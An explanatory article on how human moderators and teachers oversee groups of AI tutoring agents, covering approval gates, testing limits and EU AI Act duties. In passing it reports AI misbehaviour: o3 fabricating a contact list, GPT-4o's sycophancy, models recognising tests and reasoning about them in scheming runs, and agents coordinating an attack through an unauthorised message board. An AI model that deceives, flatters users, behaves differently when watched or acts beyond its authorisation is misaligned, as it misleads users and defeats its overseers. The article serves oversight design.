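# Human moderators and teachers as supervisors of groups of AI agents

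## What human supervisors of AI agents do

A human supervisor of AI agents watches over programs that act partly on their own, and can set their limits, stop them or correct their output. Companies, online communities and schools can run such programs in groups. In a class chat, for example, one program may explain the material while another plays a fellow student and a third takes notes. The supervisor of such a group has to judge the messages that people receive. She also has to monitor what the programs pass to one another, because one program's mistake can appear in another's output.

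An AI agent is a program built on a language model (software trained on large amounts of text to generate more text) that pursues a task over several steps and can send messages or use tools. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes these steps as a loop in which the program plans, acts, observes the result and starts again. A tutor agent, for example, picks an explanation, posts it, reads the student's reply and chooses what to post next. Under the report's definition, a program that produces one answer and stops is not an agent.

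A multi-agent system consists of several AI agents that exchange messages or share a workspace, with or without people among them. Two agents that only read and write the same file form such a system, because what one writes changes what the other does. Some systems include a coordinating agent, which decides which agent speaks or acts next. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) describes the version common in office work, where a central agent splits a job into parts, hands each part to a specialised agent and assembles the results. The central agent's mistakes affect all the others, which generally cannot see the whole task and so have little to check it against.

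Systems of connected agents are still fairly new outside research. When Reid and colleagues consulted a selection of Australian and other firms up to mid-2026, they found that many used several agents but few deliberately connected them. The main exception was coding tools that start several worker agents at once.

### Moderators and teachers

A moderator is a person who enforces the rules of a shared space and can warn, mute or remove the agents in it. A teacher is a person who is responsible for how the agents help or harm learners and who corrects how the agents teach. Human tutors count as teachers here.

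"Moderator" and "teacher" are also used as names for software. A "moderator agent" can be an agent that assigns turns, and in SimClass, a simulated classroom, an AI agent plays the teacher. Such programs can do some of the work, but they cannot answer to a parent or an examiner for the results. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions and the limits on it, much as managers answer for their staff. By that standard, an agent called a moderator or teacher still needs a party to answer for it.

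Moderators and teachers look for different faults in agents. A moderator has good reason to mute an agent that posts six replies a minute in a study group, even if all of them are correct, because it leaves students no chance to contribute. A teacher should step in when a tutor agent politely waits its turn but hands over the finished solution to every exercise on the first request. The agent breaks no rule of conduct, but the students are copying when they ought to be working. A moderator can often settle a matter by deleting a message, whereas a teacher who deletes a wrong explanation still has to give the right one to the students who read it. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) write in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* that once a system stands between teacher and student, oversight is one of the few ways left to meet the duty of care towards students.

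In a small setting, one person is usually both moderator and teacher, and the two roles can conflict. For example, muting a tutor agent during a lesson restores order but leaves the students without help.

For example, one teacher might supervise and moderate six chat rooms, each with five students and three AI agents, for a total of 30 students and 18 agents. In each room, a tutor agent explains the material, and a peer agent plays a fellow student and tries exercises where the students can see its work. A note-taking agent keeps a shared summary, which the students use for revision and the tutor agent reads before the next lesson.

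### In the loop and on the loop

Writers on AI often describe a human supervisor as "in the loop" or "on the loop", but they use the two phrases loosely. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) distinguishes them by the person's causal role. A person in the loop must contribute before the process can produce any output, while a person on the loop can prevent, change or override output that the process produces by default.

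In the six rooms, a teacher who leaves for ten minutes is in the loop if the tutor agent's next message waits in a queue until she returns, and on the loop if the message goes to the students anyway. The queue is an approval gate, a point where an agent's message or action waits until a person approves, edits or rejects it.

A small change in design can move the teacher from one to the other. Baum and Laux discuss an older scale of automation. At one level the computer acts if the human approves, and at the next it acts unless the human vetoes the action in time. Baum and Laux consider this a change in kind, although the scale treats it as one more step towards machine control. The classroom supports their view. If messages post automatically after 20 seconds unless the teacher objects, all of them go out when she is absent, but if they wait for her approval, none do.

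A person on the loop can make her corrections at different times:

- Before the run, she sets bounds on what the agents may do. Baum and Laux call this anticipatory, and they count it as supervision only if she can look at how the agents behaved and revise the bounds. A choice that nobody can revisit is ordinary design.
- During the run, she watches and can step in at once. This is synchronous oversight, or live monitoring.
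- After the run, she reads the records and changes how the agents will behave next time. This is asynchronous oversight, or log review.

Only a supervisor who steps in during the run can change the particular message she is reading. Her supervision is synchronous if she can act before the message takes effect, however long that takes. If notes go out to students every Monday whether or not anyone has looked at them, Baum and Laux would class a teacher's reading them the Friday before as synchronous, with a delay, and her reading them on Tuesday as asynchronous. The tutors whom Faas and colleagues followed supervised asynchronously. They read logs of students' chats with a single AI learning assistant after the chats had ended, and were never sure that their comments changed anything.

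One person can hold several of these positions at once, since a position applies to a particular process. The teacher of the six rooms might write the agents' rules in advance, interrupt a live chat, and have to approve each set of notes before the students see it. She would then be on the loop for the chat and in the loop for the notes.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls in-the-loop control, in which a person must approve each action, the strongest of its options but also the slowest, and warns that it decays into rubber-stamping as the volume rises. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who is prepared for the task and in a position to monitor and intervene, so that the risk falls substantially. By that definition, a teacher who clicks "approve" on 200 messages without reading them is in the loop but is not an overseer. Even a careful approver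 has trouble judging the process from outside, because she has become a working part of it. Baum and Laux allow one person to fill both roles, but suggest adding a second person further off, who looks at patterns across many decisions, or building the system to show the approver where her judgement departs from an independent benchmark.

They also ask whether the supervisor forms her judgement independently or through the system itself. This matters a good deal when a teacher has six rooms to follow, because if she reads only the note-taking agents' summaries, she will miss any student's confusion that the agents didn't record.

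The terms are not settled. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* includes a third position, "over the loop", for a person who sets objectives and reviews overall results. This seems to combine correction before the run and correction after it, which Baum and Laux treat separately. Whichever label is used, it is safer to ask what the system does when the person does nothing than to rely on the label.

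### One wrong explanation in one room

In room 3, a student asks for the average speed of a car that drives 120 km at 60 km/h and returns at 40 km/h. The tutor agent posts 50 km/h, the mean of the two speeds. The right answer is 48 km/h, because the car takes two hours out and three hours back, covering 240 km in five hours. The peer agent then tries an example with speeds of 30 and 70 km/h and gets 50 again, but the right answer is 42. The note-taking agent adds a rule to the summary that the average speed for a return trip is the mean of the two speeds. The tutor agent reads the summary before the next lesson and treats the rule as settled.

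If each agent is checked only against its own job, the peer agent passes because it practises what the tutor agent explained and its arithmetic is correct. The note-taking agent passes because it summarised the lesson faithfully. The tutor agent fails, but only if the check includes a question of this type. Even if somebody repairs the tutor agent that evening, the false rule is still in the notes and can return to the lesson from there. Reid and colleagues make the general point in their 2025 report that agents that are safe individually are not necessarily safe as a group. A supervisor therefore also has to track where an explanation goes after the tutor agent gives it.

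In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested how readily errors spread this way by planting a single false claim in groups of agents. They counted an agent as having adopted the claim if its output stated or relied on it. By the end, about 82 to 100 per cent of the agents had adopted it, depending on how the group was connected. Groups with a central hub did worst.

Their model of the spread is short enough to try on room 3. An error grows at first if

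βρ(A) > δ

where β is the chance that an agent picks up the claim from another agent whose output it reads, δ is the rate at which agents drop the claim again, and ρ(A) measures how densely the agents are connected. For three agents that all read one another, ρ(A) is 2. In decentralised groups Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.37 and δ at 0.025, which would put 0.74 on the left against 0.025 on the right. These values come from frameworks for collaborative work, and a tutoring room could well differ. But in the main version of the model δ never rose above 0.025 for any arrangement of agents, so the groups hardly ever shed the claim unaided.

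Repetition does not always make matters worse. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) reports 500 experiments in which agents answered a question one after another, each seeing the original question and all the earlier answers. In chains of three agents, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The set-up was more favourable than room 3 because every agent produced a fresh answer to the question, whereas a note-taking agent only has to summarise what others posted.

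The three agents in a room may well run on the same language model, in which case they are likely to share its blind spots. Using different models only partly solves the problem. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60 per cent of the time.

The students have seen the rule three times, from what look like three sources. *Multi-Agents are Social Groups* (2024) found that participants reported more pressure to conform when they faced five agents than when they faced one. They also reported more pressure from three agents than from one when the agents disagreed with them. These participants were reporting the pressure they felt about opinions, and pressure about a sum may be easier to resist because students can check the answer. Still, a student in room 3 who suspects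 that the answer is 48 would have to disagree with two agents and a set of notes.

Something similar happened outside the classroom in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, an agent running OpenAI's o3 model invented a contact list of 93 people. According to Reid and colleagues, a second agent created an empty file with a suitable name when asked to look up the list, and agents that later found the file took it as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for four days while people repeatedly told them there was nothing to find. A person ended the search after each agent had run for more than eight hours.

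The operators later banned o3 from the Village after months of similar fabrications. A ban is a moderator's simplest remedy, but this one came after the damage was done. Banning the tutor agent in room 3 would leave the false rule in the notes, and the teacher would still have to delete it and tell five students that the answer is 48.

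## How standing supervision differs from one-off human testing

In standing supervision, a named person with power to intervene oversees a system for as long as it runs, whereas in one-off human testing, people try or rate it for a limited period, usually before release. Testers who tried the tutor agent before the start of term might have caught its mistake about average speed, but they could not have deleted the false rule from room 3's notes because they would have finished by then.

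A one-off test produces an estimate of how well the system works, a list of faults to fix and usually a decision on whether to release it. It does not give anyone the power to interrupt a later lesson. The testers are not responsible for the students in that lesson and do not know what has changed since the test.

| | One-off human testing | Standing supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Find out whether a system is good enough to release, or better than another version | Keep the system within its limits and protect the people who use it |
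| Timing | Days or weeks, usually before release | As long as the system runs |
| Authority | Testers report faults, and the developer or school decides what to do | The supervisor can hold back, correct or delete messages and can mute or stop agents |
| Information | Prepared tasks, often with known answers | Real conversations, shared notes, and changes in the agents or the class |
| Accountability | Testers answer for the quality of the test | The supervisor answers to students or members for how she oversees the agents |
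| Product | An error rate, a list of faults, a release decision | Corrections, revised rules, a record of interventions |

The same person can both test an agent and supervise it. A teacher who spends an afternoon in August giving the tutor agent arithmetic problems is testing it. She is supervising it in September, when she follows its work in room 3 and can interrupt. A trial can also include supervision. In a trial of Google's LearnLM tutor, human tutors approved its messages before students received them.

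Testers have the advantage in one row of the table. A tester who chose the return-trip problem knows that the answer is 48 km/h, whereas a supervisor has to notice that an agent's answer of 50 is wrong while 17 other agents are also posting. But the supervisor sees problems that no tester thought to set.

### What 200 clean conversations prove

Suppose that testers hold 200 conversations with the tutor agent and find no serious error. The agent's true failure rate could still be above zero. If it fails in a share p of conversations, and the conversations are independent of one another, the chance that all 200 are clean is

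(1 − p)²⁰⁰

An agent that makes a serious error in one conversation out of 200 (0.5%) has about a 37% chance of getting through a 200-conversation test without one. At an error rate of 1%, the chance is about 13%, and at 1.5% it drops just below 5%. A test of 200 conversations without a serious error therefore puts the failure rate below about 1.5% at 95% confidence, meaning that an agent with a higher rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests.

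For samples larger than about 30, the upper limit is roughly 3/n, where n is the number of clean trials, so 200 clean trials give an upper limit of about 1.5%.

At a rate of 1.5%, 150 of 10,000 conversations would contain a serious error. The six rooms would reach 10,000 conversations in about a school year if each of the 30 students talked to the tutor agent twice a day. The real rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test cannot show that. The testers would need 3,000 conversations without a serious error to lower the limit to one in 1,000. A single failure among the 200 would raise the limit from 1.5% to about 2.4%.

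Drug researchers apply the same rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that "zero events" does not mean a drug is safe, and tells reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

Thoroughness matters a great deal when testing a tutor agent, because a tester in a hurry is likely to accept a wrong answer such as an average speed of 50 km/h. If testers notice only half of the serious errors, the 1.5% limit applies to the errors they would notice, and the limit for all serious errors doubles to 3%, or 300 in 10,000 conversations.

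The count of 200 can also mislead. If the testers ask the agent the same ten questions 20 times each, they learn little about how it handles the rest of the course. The rule also applies to parts of a sample, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for age and gender groups in drug trials. If 40 of the 200 conversations were with students learning in a second language, the limit for those students is 3/40, or 7.5%.

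### What the bound leaves out

The 3/n bound applies only to the system as it was during the test and to users like those who took part, so there is no bound for a group that was left out. Adult testers tend to write full questions, whereas a 12-year-old may paste in a photo of her homework and type "??". OpenAI similarly concedes in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality cannot suit all of ChatGPT's users, who then numbered 500 million a week.

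The model underneath an agent can also change. Many schools will rent a model from a company that can replace it under the same name. OpenAI made five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o within a year of launching it in ChatGPT, according to its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). If the provider replaces the tutor agent's model in October, the 200 conversations from August were with an agent that the students no longer use.

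Memory changes how an agent behaves even when nobody updates the agent. By December the tutor agent works from months of shared notes that no tester has seen. If testers hold 200 conversations and start each one without those notes, they only test the agent as it was on its first day. OpenAI reported that ChatGPT's memory of a user made flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory broadly increases flattery.

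Faults that arise between agents are the hardest to test for. Testers could hold 200 conversations with each of the three agents separately and still not learn how often the note-taking agent turns the tutor agent's mistake into a rule. To find out, they would have to run whole rooms over many lessons and count rooms instead of conversations. Suppose all six rooms run for a term and no false rule enters the notes. The 3/n shortcut doesn't work when n is only 6, but solving (1 − p)⁶ = 0.05 gives an upper limit of about 39%, so it would still be possible that more than a third of rooms pick up a false rule each term. Lowering the limit to 5% would take about 60 rooms, again with no false rules. Few schools can run a test that large, so someone has to keep reading the notes.

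### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, confirm their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this behaviour sycophancy. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and published its account on 2 May.

The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal, which had limited flattery. The user ratings probably made the flattery worse, because people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them.

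Before release, the update's automated test results generally looked good, and the small number of real users who tried it seemed to like it. No test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk for some time. The company also has experienced staff talk at length with each new model, and some of them reported that this one "felt" slightly off. None mentioned sycophancy by name, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI trusted the good test results over the staff's vague unease, which it later called the wrong decision.

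For the next two days staff monitored early use and users' feedback, and by Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. The change quickly reduced much of the harm. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The testers who felt uneasy could only report it, while the people who watched the model in use could act within hours, as the table's "Authority" row shows. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as grounds for blocking a launch even when the measurements look good. That gives testers' impressions more weight, but only before release.

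The users' approval in the trial is a warning for schools. A student may well give a thumbs-up to a tutor agent that praises her wrong answer, so students' ratings alone are poor evidence of good teaching.

This case is only a limited guide to the six rooms. GPT-4o was a single model talking to one person at a time, so the case provides no evidence about faults between agents, and the only account of the testing is OpenAI's own. OpenAI also had feedback from a huge number of users, so a teacher with 30 students might need much longer than two days to notice a similar shift in tone.

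### Models that recognise a test

The bound also no longer holds if an agent behaves better in a test than in a lesson. An agent could do this deliberately only if it could tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use. The models judged 746 records of chats and agents' work sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test record as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three commercial families (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google), the newest model scored highest.

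These figures measure what a model can tell when asked directly, not how often it considers this unprompted or whether it then acts differently. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound. The researchers took their real records, which include a good deal of coding, from public collections and do not claim that the records represent school lessons.

Testers cannot count on an agent to mention that it has recognised a test. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six models whose internal workings are open to inspection. They could separate test prompts from real ones with a score above 0.7 in every model, using the numbers that the model's best-performing layer computes while it reads a prompt. They then had another AI model search the six models' answers to 1,000 test prompts for any sign of awareness. It found none in at least 93.9%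 of each model's answers. The internal signal also did not reliably predict which answers would contain a sign, as the correlation stayed below 0.19.

In 2025, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of what Li and colleagues describe as scheming runs. By 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models had.

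It is less clear whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour much. Anthropic judged that this recognition appeared to have only modest effects in Claude Opus 4.8, but called the trend worth watching. The company again reported significant rates of awareness in Claude Mythos 5, which did not always put that awareness into words. Heidari and colleagues recount that one outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a leading model's alignment (how far the model acts as its developers intend) because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

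The likely harm from a tutor agent is ordinary. For example, it might offer patient hints when a message looks like a test of good tutoring, but hand over the full solution when a tired student types "just tell me". Testers can make this less likely by writing messages the way students do and running whole lessons instead of single questions. They can also compare the results with real lessons, but that requires someone who is still observing the agent after release.

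### What testing does better

A teacher who supervises a tutor agent cannot have students ask it the same questions every month. If the agent seems worse in October than in September, the reason may be a new topic or a noisy class rather than a change in the agent. A tester can put the same 200 questions to the old and new versions and compare the answers.

Developers rely heavily on such comparisons. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for a model released that September, compares Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI also reruns tricks that once got past its models' safeguards to check that they no longer work. A school can do the same on a small scale. Once a teacher has found the mistake about average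 speed, they can add the return-trip problem to the fixed set and require every later version of the tutor agent to solve it.

Scores of this kind show which version is better, but often reveal little about how often either will fail in use. OpenAI built some of its test sets from conversations that its existing models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. It also advises against comparing scores across its safety reports, because the questions and the marking change over time. A school that changes its questions or marking should therefore retest the old version along with the new one.

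Testing is also the right way to find out how agents handle dangerous situations, because no teacher should have to wait until a real student is at risk. A tester can play a student who hints at self-harm over several messages, none alarming alone, and see whether the tutor agent notices. OpenAI runs tests of this type and has a separate set for users under 18.

Even a test needs somebody in charge while it runs, especially when it involves many agents. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents coordinated a multi-day attack on another company through an unauthorised message board.

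Tests can also be set up incorrectly. Nineteen days after publishing the Astra report, OpenAI corrected some of the model's results on health questions for this reason. It had already added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. In addition to testing Astra, OpenAI uses automated monitoring when it runs the model internally with tools. The monitoring looks for misbehaviour and alerts people who can stop the work.

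### The handover from testers to supervisors

A supervisor who receives only the words "passed testing" has little to work with. The teacher of the six rooms should get the following before the first lesson:

- The exact set-up that the testers used: the model version, the agents' instructions and tools, which agents read one another's messages, and what was in their memory. She needs this to tell whether the system in her rooms is still the one that passed.
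- The number of conversations, who took part and how the testers looked for errors. With these she can work out the bound, and see which students it leaves out.
- Every fault the testers found, with an example, including faults that the developer has since repaired or decided to tolerate. A repaired fault can come back with the next update.
- The testers' doubts, even those that no measurement supported. In the GPT-4o case these were the only warning.
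- Any later correction to the results.

If a teacher learns that the 200 clean test conversations were all with adults, each with one agent and an empty memory, she should read the shared notes early and often and give extra attention to the youngest students. The test results don't measure how well she spots errors, so that needs a separate check with known errors planted among the agents' messages.

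The handover should also settle which changes call for a new test. These should include a new model, new instructions, a new tool, an added agent or a change in which agents read one another. The system should also be tested again before it is used with an age group or subject that the testers didn't try, and after a serious fault in a live lesson, since the first test missed something.

The size of the new test depends on the change. Rerunning the fixed set of questions may be enough after a small change to one agent's wording, but a new model or a new connection between agents requires trials of whole rooms. Changes that will go live together need to be tested together, since each part of the GPT-4o update had looked fine separately.

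Testers need to schedule retests because the agents' memory grows gradually, and no single event marks the change. For example, every half-term they could copy the agents' current notes into a spare room and test the agents there. That would let them test the tutor agent as it is in November without putting any student at risk.

Schools also depend on the provider to tell them when a model changes. OpenAI did not announce the April 2025 update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes gave too little detail. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes and to list known limitations. A school whose provider makes no such promise can ask the model the same few questions every week and treat a sudden shift in the answers as a sign that the model has changed. Until the full test is done, the teacher can hold the tutor agent's messages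 for approval or go back to the previous version, if the provider still offers it.

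## Giving moderators and teachers duties, powers and a place in the system

Before the first lesson, the school should write down the duties of the moderator and the teacher, and give each of them the controls they need to carry them out. A role description that contains only "monitors the AI agents" leaves unclear whether the person may interrupt the agents. For each duty, the description should also state what the person must see, what they decide and which power lets them act on that decision.

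| Role | Duty | What she must see | What she decides | Power she needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderator | Leave students room to talk | How often each agent posts, and which students have gone quiet | Whether an agent is crowding students out | Mute or remove an agent |
| Moderator | Enforce the rules of conduct | The current rules and the messages that break them | Whether to delete a message or tighten a rule | Undo an action, change the conduct rules |
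| Teacher | Keep bad explanations from reaching students | The draft and the question it answers | Whether to send, edit or reject it | Hold a message |
| Teacher | Correct what students have already read | The agents' messages and the students' own work | Who needs the correction and how to explain it | Speak in the room |
| Teacher | Keep the shared notes accurate | The notes, their earlier versions and which agents read them | Which entries to remove | Undo an action |
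| Teacher | Improve how the agents teach | Patterns across several lessons | Whether the agents need new instructions | Change the teaching rules |
| Both | Stop a fault that is spreading | Messages between agents as well as those to students | Whether the room can safely continue | Pause a room |
| Both | Protect a student at risk | The student's own words | Whether to involve a counsellor, a parent or the emergency services | Call for help |

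If one person is both moderator and teacher, she needs the powers of both roles. If two people share the roles, they should agree in advance whose decision is final. A workable rule is that either can pause a room, but only the teacher can restart the lesson.

Some duties belong to neither the moderator nor the teacher. *Developing Guidelines for Human-LLM Agent Teams* (Yurrita, Dell'Anna and colleagues, 2026) divides 24 guidelines among the agents, the people who work with them, the designers of the team and the organisation around it. It makes the organisation responsible for training staff and auditing the teams, and the designers responsible for making the agents modular. Modularity matters to the moderator because she can remove the peer agent from room 3 only if somebody built the room to run without it. The guidelines draw on 93 studies and the views of 25 experts, but they are meant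 for workplaces, so a school would have to try them out.

### Responsibility without power

Suppose the school makes the teacher responsible for the shared notes, but the software only lets her read them. At ten past nine she finds the false rule about average speed and reports it to the company that supplies the agents. At half past nine the tutor agent teaches from the same notes, which she has a duty to correct but no power to change.

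*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "pseudo-options" for controls that only seem to make a difference. Its examples are a broken stop button and a workplace that ignores the supervisor's actions by default. A button that halts a whole production line is a real option, even if the supervisor will rarely want to press it. A single pause button for all six rooms would also be a real option, but a teacher will hesitate to stop five good lessons because of a fault in room 3, so each room should have its own button.

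A lack of power can also change how supervisors see their part in what happens. In *Don't blame me* (2026), participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a drone crash. A teacher who believes her actions change nothing has little reason to read messages carefully, but this finding concerns only what people felt and doesn't show that supervisors without power pay less attention.

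### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. On their account, a supervisor is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about her situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each intervention would achieve.
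- Self-control: she can choose any of the actions open to her and carry it through, which requires her to stay attentive.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, and gives due weight to the interests of users and others.

A person with causal power, epistemic access and self-control is morally responsible for the outcome, so Sterz and colleagues describe effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. By this standard, the teacher with read-only notes is not morally responsible for the lesson at half past nine, regardless of her role description. Effectiveness is a matter of degree, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much a given setting needs.

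Epistemic access is usually easier for moderators than for teachers. A moderator needs no mathematics to see that an agent posts six times a minute, whereas a teacher has to know the subject and read the student's question. In the six rooms, epistemic access is probably the first condition to fail, because while she reads one chat, 15 agents are active in the other five.

Self-control is harder for a moderator whose rooms are quiet. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a person overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles whose mind wanders because the work is so dull. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) connects Sterz and colleagues' conditions to job design, and recommends giving supervisors stimulating tasks and autonomy. A moderator who also talks with students may therefore stay more alert than one who only watches a screen.

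Deadlines and paperwork can distort the intentions of even well-meaning supervisors. A teacher who has to finish a topic by Friday is tempted to approve an explanation she would otherwise question. Sterz and colleagues warn that people who must file a report after overriding a system may let a bad output stand if they think they cannot justify the override. A school that wants written reasons for rejected messages should sometimes ask for reasons for approved ones too.

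Viberg, Cukurova and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education*, discuss another set of four conditions, which they take from Cavalcante and colleagues. These concern the arrangement around the supervisor more than the supervisor herself, and both roles can use them to check the six rooms:

- AI has a bounded field of action in morally sensitive areas. The school might keep final grades, discipline and any talk of self-harm out of the agents' hands.
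- People and AI have compatible ideas of the task. This fails if the tutor agent aims for a finished exercise while the teacher wants the student to find the method.
- People's responsibilities match their actual capacity for control. One teacher cannot read everything that 18 agents post, so the school has to narrow her duty, perhaps to the notes and certain kinds of message, or add staff. A moderator who covers all six rooms has the same problem.
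- Clear links connect what AI does to human decisions. For any message, the teacher should be able to find out which rules applied and who, if anyone, approved it.

Viberg and colleagues report on a 2025 workshop where researchers agreed that no single form of oversight is enough. The participants also warned that excessive monitoring can reduce people's freedom to act, and the report raises the risk that companies misuse the data. A live view of the six rooms also shows 30 students' mistakes, so the school should limit who can open it and how long it keeps the records.

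### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of the systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A school is normally a deployer, but one that builds its own group of agents may be both.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Sterz and colleagues quote the version that the European Parliament approved in 2024. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, it requires that the supervisor can:

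- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state, for example with a stop button

Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A school that appoints a teacher but gives her no control over the notes would struggle to show that she has that authority.

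Sterz and colleagues point out that Article 14's list covers the system's output but not its input. This is a serious gap for a group of agents. The false rule in room 3 reached the tutor agent as input, through the notes, so a teacher who saw only the tutor agent's messages would find the rule only after the agent had repeated it.

Annex III of the Act lists four high-risk uses in education:

- deciding who is admitted to an institution or which one they attend
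- evaluating learning outcomes, including when the results steer a student's learning
- assessing what level of education a person will receive or can access
- watching for prohibited behaviour during tests

A tutor agent that only answers questions does not clearly belong to any of these. If it marks exercises and uses the marks to choose the next topic, it probably counts as evaluating learning outcomes. The Act exempts some systems that do only minor tasks, so each school has to check its own case.

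The high-risk duties were due to apply to these uses from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved the duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including education, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under other EU safety laws.

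### The path of a message

When a student in room 3 asks a question, the coordinating agent chooses the tutor agent to answer. The tutor agent writes a draft and returns it to the coordinating agent, which passes it to the students, the peer agent and the note-taking agent. A person can connect to this path at five places:

1. Rules apply before any agent writes. Some are instructions in the agents' prompts, which a model may fail to follow. Others, such as a limit of two posts a minute, can be ordinary program code that works whatever the model does.
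2. The approval gate comes after the coordinating agent and before every recipient.
3. The live view shows the messages as the agents wrote them, the coordinating agent's choices and the drafts waiting at the gate.
4. The stop control mutes an agent or pauses a room. It should act directly on the software that runs the agents, because a coordinating agent might misread a request to stop.
5. The log records drafts, edits, rejections and deliveries, as well as everything the supervisors do. The software should write it, since an agent's account of its own work may leave things out.

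If the gate covers only messages to students, the note-taking agent can read the tutor agent's draft and copy a false rule into the notes while the teacher is still deciding. The gate also has to cover changes to shared files and anything agents send each other by other routes, such as the unauthorised message board that METR investigated.

The gate does not have to hold every message. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026) describes a content moderation system in which a separate model estimates how likely a language model is to be wrong and uses the estimate to decide which cases go to human reviewers. A school could do something similar, but any error the estimate missed would go straight to the students. Always holding certain kinds of message, such as new entries in the notes, is safer.

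The following pseudocode puts the path together. The 120-second limit is only an example, since the right delay depends on the lesson.

```
permissions:
  moderator: speak, mute, remove, undo, pause,
             change_conduct_rules, call_help
  teacher:   speak, hold, undo, pause, resume,
             change_teaching_rules, call_help

deliver(message, room):
  log("draft", message)
  if blocked(message, room):          # muted, paused or against a rule
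    log("blocked", message)
    return

  if needs_approval(message, room):
    answer = ask(room.teacher, message, limit = 120 seconds)
    if answer is missing:
      log("expired", message)
      show_students("Your teacher will come back to this.")
      alert(room.backup_person)
      return
    if answer is reject:
      log("rejected", message)
      return
    message = answer.text             # approved or edited

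  if blocked(message, room):          # check again after the wait
    log("blocked", message)
    return
  send(message, room.students, room.agents)
  log("delivered", message)

command(person, power, target):
  if power in permissions[person.role]:
    carry_out(power, target)
    log("done", person, power, target)
  else:
    log("refused", person, power, target)
```

If nobody answers within the time limit, the program doesn't post the draft, shows the students a fixed notice and alerts a second person. The program checks for blocks again after the wait because the moderator may have muted the agent or paused the room in the meantime. Without that check, a message that the teacher approved just after the moderator paused the room would still appear there.

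Holding back a message is a safe default for an explanation of average speed, but not when a student has written that she wants to hurt herself, because she would get only silence or a vague notice. For such cases, school staff should write a reply in advance with details of where to get help. That reply should go out at once, along with an alert to the teacher and a second person.

### SimClass without a human teacher

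SimClass has no human teacher in the live class, so it is a useful system for trying out these connections. *Simulating Classroom Education with LLM-Empowered Agents* (Zhang, Zhang-Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a class in which a student meets a teacher agent, an assistant agent and four classmate agents called Class Clown, Deep Thinker, Note Taker and Inquisitive Mind. A manager agent, which the student cannot see, chooses who acts next.

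At each step t, the manager agent receives the state of the class, Sₜ, which consists of the material taught so far, the conversation so far and the roles in the class. It then makes a choice:

Sₜ → (aₜ, fₜ)

Here aₜ is the agent that acts next and fₜ is what it does. Only the teacher agent can present the lecture script or move to the next slide, but any agent can join the conversation. After each action, the system waits until the student speaks or a set time runs out, and then the manager agent chooses again.

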